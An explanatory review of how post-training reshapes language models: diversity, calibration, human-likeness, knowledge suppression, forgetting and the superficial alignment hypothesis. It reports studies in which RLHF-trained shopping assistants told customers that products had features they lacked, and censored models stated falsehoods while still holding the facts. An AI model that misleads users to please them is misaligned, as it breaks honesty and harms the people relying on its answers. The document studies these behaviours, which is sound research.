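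Jang and colleagues also checked whether any further training would have the same effect. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens without instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruct version reached 0.540. In another test, they scaled the parameter changes from OLMo 2's SFT by different amounts and added them to the base model. The distance rose with the scale, reaching 0.410 at 125 per cent, about as high as after DPO.

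SFT does not have to narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models' answers could vary too little or too much compared with a target, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning could correct either error. The usual loss of variety probably comes more from the narrow range of answers in ordinary instruction data than from imitation itself.

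Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83 per cent of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following exact instructions, compared with 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics and less than 10 per cent on one of two coding tests. In creative writing, where no answer is wrong, an AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct versions' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

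Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot restore diversity just by changing how a model is used after training. They base this on finding that turning off the Think version's written reasoning did not make its final answers more varied. This finding is narrower than their conclusion because they did not test asking the model for several answers at once. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on Tülu 3, that method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

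### Confidence

A narrower distribution also affects calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. To measure it, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90 per cent confidence and gets 70 right, then answers another 100 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps are 20 and 5 points, and the calibration error is

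0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that GPT-4's calibration error rose about tenfold after post-training, from 0.007 to 0.074, on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. After post-training, the model's confidence was therefore off by 7.4 percentage points on average. OpenAI did not give separate figures for SFT and RLHF, so the increase can be attributed only to post-training as a whole.

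The sharpening in Zhang and colleagues' formula would produce this kind of error. If a well-calibrated base model gives one of two answers a probability of 70 per cent and γ is 2, training raises that probability to 84 per cent. The model still prefers the same answer, which is right 70 per cent of the time, so it is now overconfident by 14 points. A higher temperature would undo this change, because the sharpening is the same for every question. Real models do not all change so evenly. For some of Jang and colleagues' prompts, GPT-4o's two most probable options were more than 14 nats apart. Turning that gap into a 70 to 30 split would require a temperature of nearly 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

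Agreement between repeated answers, another common sign of confidence, also becomes less useful. Karouzos and colleagues compared the accuracy of single answers with that of a vote, which takes the most common answer among 16. On school mathematics, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think version's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93 per cent of the time and partly because its answers were nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common errors, voting made every model less accurate. When a model's most common answer is a misconception, agreement among its answers indicates an error.

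Asking a model to state its confidence can recover some of the calibration its probabilities have lost. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), found that the confidence ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude expressed in words was usually better calibrated than their answer probabilities on three question-answering tests, often cutting the calibration error by about half. These were finished models, so the result does not show that stated confidence was as well calibrated as a base model's probabilities.

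In 2026, Jang and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model can describe and what it does. When GPT-4o made one choice at a time, its choices were 0.52 away from the target distribution. When it wrote out the whole distribution in a single answer, the distance was 0.03. Describing the distribution was easy, though, because the prompt stated the probabilities.

In a harder test, the model had to estimate how people had answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys. The usual method is to have a model answer in the role of many different people, each with given traits such as age, sex and income, and add up the replies. This produced results at a distance of 0.46 from the real survey, while asking once for the distribution of answers reduced the distance to 0.22. An error of 0.22 is still large, but the improvement shows that GPT-4o had knowledge of public opinion after post-training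 that its individual answers did not reflect. The result concerns disagreement among people rather than the model's certainty about a fact, so it only partly answers whether stated confidence repairs calibration.

### Predicting what people do

If post-training concentrates a model's probability on the best answer, the model may become worse at predicting how people behave, because people vary and make mistakes. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Each transcript records one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and every choice. In one experiment, participants decided whether items such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were real words.

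The models read the transcripts and assigned a probability to each response the person gave. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. A response with a probability of 80 per cent scores 0.22, and one with 1 per cent scores 4.6. Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, and expressed the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

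Post-trained models did worse in almost every comparison. The average d was 0.11 for instruct models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that had also learned to process images. These differences are modest, since by convention even 0.2 is a small effect. They were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture people's mental shortcuts, which training for correct reasoning then overwrites. The chat format does not explain the gap, since the main results were obtained without it and the instruct models did even worse with it.

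The gap has grown with each generation of Alibaba's models. For instruct models, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so worse pretraining does not explain the widening gap. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, because it includes SFT, preference training and RLVR, and Alibaba changed its methods between generations.

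Overconfidence alone does not explain why post-trained models predict people's choices less well than their base models. Suppose people choose A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. A model that gives A a 70 per cent probability has an average score of 0.61, while one that gives A 99 per cent has a worse score of 1.39. Yet both models predict A, and both are right 70 per cent of the time. If overconfidence were the whole explanation, post-trained models would predict people's most likely choices as accurately as their base models. Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of options and found that the post-trained models were less accurate. The check does not show how much of the total gap in scores this accounts for.

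Giving the models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis, barely changed their predictions (d between −0.02 and 0.02). This agrees with Jang and colleagues' finding that instruct models playing different people do not reproduce the spread of real people's opinions.

Later training can also make a model more like people. Researchers fine-tuned a model called Centaur on the experiments in Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. On tasks outside its training data, its predictions of human behaviour improved by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning. The loss in ordinary instruct models therefore comes from what developers train them to do, not from fine-tuning itself.

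Low variety is less of a problem when the goal is to estimate an average. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked language models and people what percentage of a group, such as women, would find an online comment toxic. For the correct answer, they used the ratings of at least 50 members of the group for each of 120 comments. The expected squared error of an estimate is

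bias² + variance

where bias is the average error and variance measures how much repeated estimates differ. A model that always gives the same estimate has no variance, so only its bias counts.

If 30 per cent of women find a comment toxic, one woman's rating of 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the average of four independent ratings has a variance of about 0.053. A model that always answers 53 per cent is wrong by 23 points, but its squared error is also about 0.053. In practice, Amin and colleagues found that a single estimate of women's judgements from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct ratings.

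Amin and colleagues attribute a model's bias partly to gaps in its pretraining data and partly to how post-training and prompts turn its knowledge into a judgement. In their framework, post-training improves estimates of an average if it reduces variance by more than it increases squared bias. The same reduction in variance would spoil a simulated survey, which needs the full spread of opinion. More reasoning did not reliably improve the estimates and sometimes made them worse. Their explanation is that a model reasoning at length tends to apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how the group would react.

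## Can RLHF overwrite what a model learned in pretraining?

Post-training can stop a model from stating something it learned in pretraining, but the knowledge often survives. In open-weight models, researchers have found that a model may still occasionally give the correct answer, or classify its own answer as false. Later training can also damage knowledge that developers did not mean to change, and SFT tends to do this more than reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence concerns SFT, DPO, RLVR or post-training as a whole, so it applies only indirectly to RLHF in the narrow sense.

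### Four meanings of "overwrite"

A model may learn in pretraining that George W. Bush was president of the United States in 2006. Later training could erase this fact, so that the model no longer holds it in any form, or suppress it, so that the model holds it but does not state it. Training could also replace the fact with another claim, such as that Al Gore was president, which the model then treats as true. Or the model could lose the fact by accident, as a side effect of training on something else.

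Each of these would leave different evidence:

| Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Erased | The base model had the fact, no prompt or internal test now recovers it, and the model relearns it no faster than a fact it never met |
| Suppressed | The model sometimes states the fact, classifies its own false answer as false, or has internal activity that separates the true claim from the false one |
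| Replaced | The model gives the new claim however the question is worded, draws conclusions from it, and has internal activity that marks it as true |
| Lost by accident | Scores fall on material that the training did not target, compared with the same model just before that training |

Unlike the other three, which describe results, accidental loss describes a cause, so a fact lost by accident may be gone or only harder to reach. Erasure is the hardest to prove, because after any number of failed attempts to recover a fact, another method might still work, and a single success would show that the fact was not erased.

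RLHF does not specifically reward erasing knowledge. A reward model scores only the answer, so a model that has lost a fact gets the same reward as one that merely avoids stating it. The KL penalty also depends only on the probabilities of answers. Once a model stops giving an answer, that answer no longer appears in its samples, and training does little more to change the knowledge behind it. RLHF is therefore more likely to suppress knowledge than to erase it, although the objective does not rule out erasure.

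### Facts before and after post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for facts inside models before and after post-training. They mainly compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which differ by all of Meta's post-training. They also tested a version that Ai2 trained from the same base model with SFT alone, and repeated the work on Mistral 7B.

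They used a method called causal tracing. As a model reads a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, known as a hidden state. Causal tracing changes one hidden state at a time to find out which ones affect the model's judgement of a fact. It takes three runs:

1. The model reads a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a program saves every hidden state.
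2. The model reads a false statement that differs only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and labels it true or false.
3. The model reads the false statement again, but the program replaces one hidden state with the one saved from the true statement at the same layer and token.

If the third run moves the model towards the label "TRUE", the replaced hidden state carried information the model uses to judge the fact. Du and colleagues measured the effect as the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "TRUE" to the probability of "FALSE". They repeated the third run for every layer and token and averaged the results over many pairs of statements to map which locations affect the label.

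The maps of influential locations were almost the same for the base and instruct models. Over seven sets of statements, their correlation ranged from 0.98 to 0.998, and the range for the SFT version was nearly identical. In both the base and instruct models, the influential locations were at the subject, the object and the last token. The correlations probably make the match look somewhat closer than it is, because Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which hides small differences. Even so, some locations differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the match is also to be expected, since any model that judges such sentences must use the subject and the object.

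Two models could store different information in the same place, so Du and colleagues also copied hidden states from one model into the other. Hidden states from the base model almost always worked in the instruct model, but the reverse often failed. The instruct model can therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, but it has also developed some that the base model cannot use.

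Du and colleagues also looked for a direction in the models' hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. They calculated it as the difference between the average hidden state for true statements and the average for false ones. For statements about cities, the base model's direction correctly classified 95.9 per cent of the instruct model's hidden states, compared with 94.7 per cent for the instruct model's own direction. Across six sets of statements, the two results never differed by more than 3.8 percentage points.

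The direction for refusal, unlike the one for truth, transferred poorly from the base model to the instruct model. It was computed from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Adding the instruct model's own direction to its hidden states made it refuse all of 100 harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8. The base model's direction worked better on the SFT version, which refused 85. Post-training seems to have changed how the model decides whether to answer much more than how it represents what is true.

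The statements were simple and unambiguous, and the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Du and colleagues checked that the result also held for 55 pairs of statements taken from the SFT data, but none of the training aimed to make the models deny these facts. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary post-training leaves simple facts in place, but not what happens when developers try to change one.

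### Suppressed answers

Some developers have tried to overwrite what a model learned in order to censor political subjects. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied open-weight models that Chinese developers train to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. In the main tests, they asked two Qwen3 models, with 32 and 8 billion parameters, 90 questions on 12 topics. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts collected from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, and checked with a second one.

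The Qwen3 models often stated falsehoods, but they sometimes answered the same questions correctly. They could also classify their own answers as true or false almost as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini, though the smaller Qwen3 model did badly with one wording of the question. Their internal activity also differed between true and false answers. These results are evidence that the models still had the facts but suppressed them. If they had lost the facts, they could not have supplied them, and if they had replaced the facts, they would have classified the false answers as true.

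Casademunt and colleagues tried several methods of getting more truthful answers, and most helped. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model originally gave 26 per cent of the collected facts, and the best method raised this to 73 per cent. The methods used no data about the censored subjects, so the model must already have contained the extra facts. Two of the methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B.

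No method removed all the false answers. The remaining ones might reflect firmer suppression, or gaps in what the models learned in pretraining. The study also cannot show how common suppression is, because Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that produced a mixture of true and false answers over questions the models always refused. They tested finished models, so the results do not show whether the models learned the censorship during SFT, RLHF or another stage of training.

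*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests RLHF more directly, comparing Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants, and their prompts described the products on sale. When the prompt stated that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had it 11.8 per cent of the time before RLHF and 67.9 per cent afterwards. When the prompt didn't say whether the product had the feature, the rate rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent.

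Liang and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the products, and used the probability of the first token as a measure of the model's "internal belief". They then calculated

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between this probability and what the assistant told the customer. An index of 0 means that the claims follow the measured belief exactly, and an index near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, and not much more confused about it.

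This failure to report a fact resembles suppression, but the fact was in the prompt, not in the model's memory. The "internal belief" is also just another model output in a different format. The experiment is good evidence that RLHF can make a model's answers to users differ from the information available to it, but weaker evidence about knowledge from pretraining.

Work on offensive language suggests how suppression might happen inside a model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, less toxic. Its average toxicity score on prompts designed to provoke toxic output fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the model's parameters had hardly changed, including those of the components that promoted toxic words. Lee and colleagues found that these components had become less active, and concluded that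 DPO had taught the model to bypass them. The researchers could also easily restore the toxic behaviour.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later corrected part of this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a study of GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241. When they set only the 256 neurons most closely linked to toxicity in the original model to their post-DPO activity, the score fell to 0.488, about 3 per cent of the full drop. Across the four models, such neurons accounted for between 2.5 and 24 per cent of the effect. The rest came from small shifts spread over all the neurons, about half of which moved the model away from toxicity and the others towards it.

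Both studies found that DPO left the original components almost unchanged. But toxicity is a tendency, and a model might store facts differently. Neither study tested reinforcement learning against a reward model.

### Teaching a model new facts

To replace a fact, a developer would have to teach the model the new claim. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how well SFT teaches a model facts it lacks. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and questions about people, places and works, such as who founded a certain movement.

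To find out what the model already knew, Gekhman and colleagues asked it each question with ten different prompts, taking its most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, as happened with 36 per cent of the questions, and as highly known if the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts.

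The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When its accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Further training taught it the rest and made it worse at other questions. The relationship was close to a straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of training examples that are known and that the model has learned, and U is the share that are unknown and that it has learned. If half the examples are unknown, and the model learns all the known ones and none of the unknown ones, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6 per cent. This falls to 36.4 per cent if the model then learns all the unknown ones too.

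The damage reached facts that the model had previously known well. The table compares a model trained only on unknown facts with one trained on facts for which its most probable answer was right with some of the ten prompts:

| Training data | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, stopped early | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly known facts | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
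| Unknown facts | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The loss therefore came from making the model learn unfamiliar facts, not from long training itself. It was clearly accidental, because the test questions did not appear in the training data. Stopping early avoided most of the loss, and also removing the examples with unfamiliar facts made almost no further difference.

Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether the model still held the facts it now got wrong. Later research points to interference between old and new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews one study in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. In another, fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions with answers like those they had learned for unknown examples. A new answer that appears in the wrong context could hide an old one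 without erasing it.

All of this training was SFT. RLHF is less likely to teach a model a new fact, because a model seldom generates a specific fact that it hasn't been trained on. Gekhman and colleagues also didn't try to replace known facts with false ones. They considered using invented facts but decided against it, because training on them might have different effects from training on real ones.

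### Losing abilities by accident

InstructGPT, the first large application of RLHF to a chat-style model, scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, including two of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), one of choosing a plausible ending for a passage (HellaSwag), and one of French to English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this accidental decline an "alignment tax", a loss of other abilities that comes with making a model behave as its users want.

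Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning step reduced the drops in performance on all the tests. The model then scored above GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still below it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, lowering the reward and never fully restoring the scores on DROP and SQuAD, even with GPT-3 as the reference model. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, whereas pretraining text covers far more.

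The lower scores do not necessarily mean that InstructGPT had forgotten any facts. SQuAD and DROP provide the passage that contains the answer, so they mainly test whether a model can find the answer and give it in the expected form. Mixing in pretraining text does not show whether facts had been forgotten either, because it prevented the declines during training rather than reversing them afterwards.

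OpenAI's next major model, GPT-4, had almost the same average exam score before and after post-training. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the base model averaged 73.7 per cent on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, and the finished model averaged 74.0 per cent. OpenAI labels this a test of the impact of RLHF, but it compares the model before and after all of post-training. Scores on some individual exams changed more. The score on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, fell from 91.4 to 86.2 per cent, while the score on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate entrance exam, rose from 57.5 to 67.5 per cent.

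Some of these changes may be due to chance. The two GRE scores correspond to 23 and 27 right answers out of 40. The average is good evidence that post-training did not cause a broad loss of academic knowledge in GPT-4, but it cannot rule out the loss of particular facts, especially ones that no exam covers.

The type of training affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, coding and following instructions. As the models trained with reinforcement learning improved on the new task, their benchmark scores stayed almost the same. Models trained with SFT reached similar results on the new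 task only with a large drop in their benchmark scores.

Their explanation is that many different answers can be correct, and the two methods choose among them differently. In an invented example, a model gives one correct answer 60 per cent of the time, a second correct answer 4 per cent of the time and wrong answers 36 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer can remove the wrong answers and keep the ratio between the two correct ones, which then appear about 94 and 6 per cent of the time. The KL divergence from the original model is then 0.45 nats. If the SFT data contain only the second answer, the model learns to give it every time. This model is also always correct, but its divergence from the original is 3.2 nats.

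How far a model moved on the new task also predicted how much it forgot elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in a small image-recognition experiment, where they could train every model to completion. KL(p₀ ‖ p) explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and KL(p ‖ p₀), the version that RLHF usually penalises, explained 93 per cent. In the language models, KL(p₀ ‖ p) explained 71 per cent.

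Further tests suggest that the data matter more than the algorithm. In the image experiment, SFT on correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to the model's original answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the language model, reinforcement learning from correct answers alone did as well as a version that also used incorrect ones. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SimPO, a relative of DPO, to train on answers from outside the model, it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. DPO on another model's answers may therefore lack the protection that RLHF gets from training on a model's own samples.

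Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether rounding could explain the unchanged parameters that Mukherjee and colleagues reported. When they repeated their training in a more precise number format, performance was the same but the parameters no longer stayed unchanged. A high count of unchanged parameters is poor evidence that a model's knowledge is intact. KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than measures of how far the parameters had moved.

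*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found the same difference between the methods when training began from unfinished base models. SFT on mathematics lowered average scores on six other benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them roughly unchanged.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested RLVR, rewarding the model only for correct answers. RLHF also trains a model on its own answers, which seems to be the feature that matters, and it usually adds a KL penalty that their experiments left out. But a reward model can also push a model far from its starting point, which would weaken the protection for what it learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning with a bad reward can do serious damage. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards destroyed a model's abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether their result holds for the largest models.

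### Do models revert towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that language models are "elastic", meaning that a model resists post-training at first, and further training then quickly pulls it back towards its pretrained behaviour. They compare the model to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. The stiff spring corresponds to pretraining, with its huge dataset, and the weak one to post-training.

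According to Ji and colleagues' theorem, if the pretraining data are k times as large as the post-training data, a small amount of new training worsens the model's fit to the post-training data roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. But the theorem treats the model as having learned all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, an assumption they name as its main limitation.

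One test of resistance used three checkpoints saved during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Researchers trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. Training on the earlier checkpoint's answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. This shows that a model can return to an earlier stage of SFT slightly more easily than it can advance to the next one. It is not direct evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because every checkpoint had already been through some SFT.

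To test whether models return to their pretrained behaviour, Ji and colleagues first trained them on up to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower after the negative training. The fall was steeper at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Similar experiments with safe and unsafe answers showed the same pattern.

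These results show that a small amount of opposite training can undo earlier SFT. They are weaker evidence that the model was returning to its pretrained state, because the second dataset taught the opposite behaviour. A stricter test would train the model on unrelated text and measure whether its answers moved closer to the base model's. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples, but relies on the experiments by Ji and colleagues for evidence of the original effect.

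Later training can sometimes override what a model learned in pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues' model lost more than a third of its accuracy on highly known facts after SFT on a dataset far smaller than its pretraining data, which a theory based only on dataset size does not easily explain. Ji and colleagues also did not test RLHF, and they say cost prevented them from following the effect through all of pretraining and post-training.

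### What a wrong answer leaves open

Of the four, suppression has the strongest evidence, which includes results from open-weight models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The evidence that facts keep the same locations and the same direction for truth comes only from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the comparison of forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning comes mainly from a model with 3 billion. Accidental loss is well established for SFT. These experiments don't show RLHF erasing a fact or replacing it with another claim, but they weren't designed to test for either.

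A wrong answer alone is not enough to tell these possibilities apart. If an instruct model names the wrong president for 2006, it may have lost the fact, or it may still have it but avoid stating it. It may also have learned a false claim, or never have learned the fact in pretraining.

If a model is asked the same question repeatedly and eventually answers correctly, that is evidence against erasure, as long as a lucky guess is unlikely. A long run of wrong answers is only weak evidence that the fact was erased. A model that gives the right answer once in a thousand attempts on average has an 84 per cent chance of never giving it in 170 independent attempts, the number of answers that Gekhman and colleagues collected for each question. Their "unknown" facts could therefore include some that the model held but rarely stated.

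## Can later training add abilities that the base model lacks?

Later training can add abilities, most clearly when SFT trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one. Reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but in some experiments it has also led models to solve problems they had failed in dozens of attempts. Almost all of the evidence on reinforcement learning concerns RLVR, in which a program checks each answer. Like RLVR, RLHF depends on what the model already writes, but its reward is a less reliable measure of correctness, so it is less likely to teach a model to solve new problems.

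### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that post-training only teaches the model which style and format to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, a small number of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

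To test this idea, the researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote most of the others. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated the fine-tuned model's answer equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

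A little SFT can evidently improve a model's answers considerably, but the experiment is weak evidence that RLHF adds nothing. The percentages include ties, so the crowd workers still preferred GPT-4's answer 57 per cent of the time. DaVinci003 started from a different base model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its RLHF. The hypothesis is also about abilities, whereas the crowd workers only chose the answer they liked better.

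In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used questions with right answers instead. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples of school mathematics, coding, following instructions and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples, D, roughly as a power law:

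accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a constant fitted for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6.

GPT-4o then sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors largely levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set, which contained 7,500 problems for mathematics.

Raghavendra and colleagues also showed that a judge can prefer the answers of a less accurate model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 mathematics problems. The version trained on mathematics solved 46.5 per cent of a set of school problems, while the version trained on LIMA solved 14.7 per cent. Yet GPT-4o, following the instructions for judges from *LIMA*, preferred the less accurate model's answers 84.4 per cent of the time. It did favour the more accurate model on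 the multi-step questions.

However, higher accuracy does not prove that SFT added an ability. A model that goes from solving a problem once in ten attempts to nine times in ten has become more reliable at something it could already do. These experiments also used only SFT, so they are not direct evidence about RLHF.

Lambert describes a broader version of the hypothesis, the elicitation theory, in which post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours from the base model. He compares the base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car, because a team can make the car much faster over a season without replacing either. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small model whose average test score rose from 35 to 48 when Ai2 updated its post-training. Lambert counts the last part of pretraining among the techniques that extract and amplify these behaviours, so the theory gives ordinary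 pretraining less credit than it first appears to.

By 2026, Lambert thought the theory suited light post-training but failed for post-training that uses a lot of compute. The boundary between the two is unclear. DeepSeek's R1 training, for example, used little compute relative to pretraining but a lot in absolute terms.

### How much information does a model need?

Part of this dispute is about words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", which *LIMA* did not define. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity that researchers can estimate. A task is a set of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. Its complexity, given a model, is

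the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on the task with access to the model's parameters

The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks need a long program without a pretrained model and only a short one with it.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three types of program. The first put a prompt with a few examples before each question, the second fine-tuned the model on a stored set of examples, and the third added a small set of new parameters. The researchers used the model to compress the stored text and did not count the code of standard Python libraries towards program length.

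On their own, the base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 545 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2 per cent. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent, and longer programs did not improve it substantially.

These results weaken one earlier argument that reasoning is more than superficial. Chen, Perin and colleagues retrained only a model's last layer and treated whatever this failed to recover as deeper than style. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same method on Olmo 3 7B, it produced programs that were longer and less accurate than the alternatives. So if retraining the last layer fails to recover a skill, that is poor evidence that the base model lacked it.

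They also compared models at different points in training. With random parameters, Olmo 3 7B never got more than 1.1 per cent of the mathematics problems right, whatever program they added. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6 per cent with a program of about 625 kilobytes, while SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, needed 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score of 58.4 per cent. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to either model. Pretraining made high scores possible, typically with megabytes to gigabytes of added information, and post-training cut that amount by several orders of magnitude.

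Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score to 82.8 per cent, so it may have done more than make existing abilities easier to reach. But a better program might raise the base model's score, and the post-training data included the training problems that accompany this mathematics test. The comparison does not separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of post-training.

The measure shows that arguments from small datasets, few changed parameters and clever prompts all concern the same quantity, which is small on these tasks. It doesn't establish how short a program must be, or how high the score, for the adaptation to count as superficial. Going from 72 to 78 per cent took about 275 times as much information, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled threshold.

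Program length also doesn't measure computing time. A short program could contain the rules of chess and a procedure for learning the game by self-play, but it might have to run for months to play well. An ability that takes little information to specify can therefore still require a lot of learning.

### One attempt or many

Another way to look for a hidden ability is to let the model try again. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each attempt, then

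pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers drawn from the n include at least one correct answer. They then average this chance over all the problems in a test.

Training can raise a model's average success rate when it gets one attempt at each problem, but lower it when it gets many. Suppose a base model solves problem A 20 per cent of the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time. After training, it solves A 90 per cent of the time and never solves B. With hundreds of attempts at each, the base model will probably solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only A.

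| Attempts | Base model on A | Base model on B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as likely to succeed when each model gets one attempt, but the base model is more likely to succeed at least once when each gets nine or more. Researchers call training "sharpening" when it raises the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) but not the chance of at least one success in many attempts (pass@k at large k).

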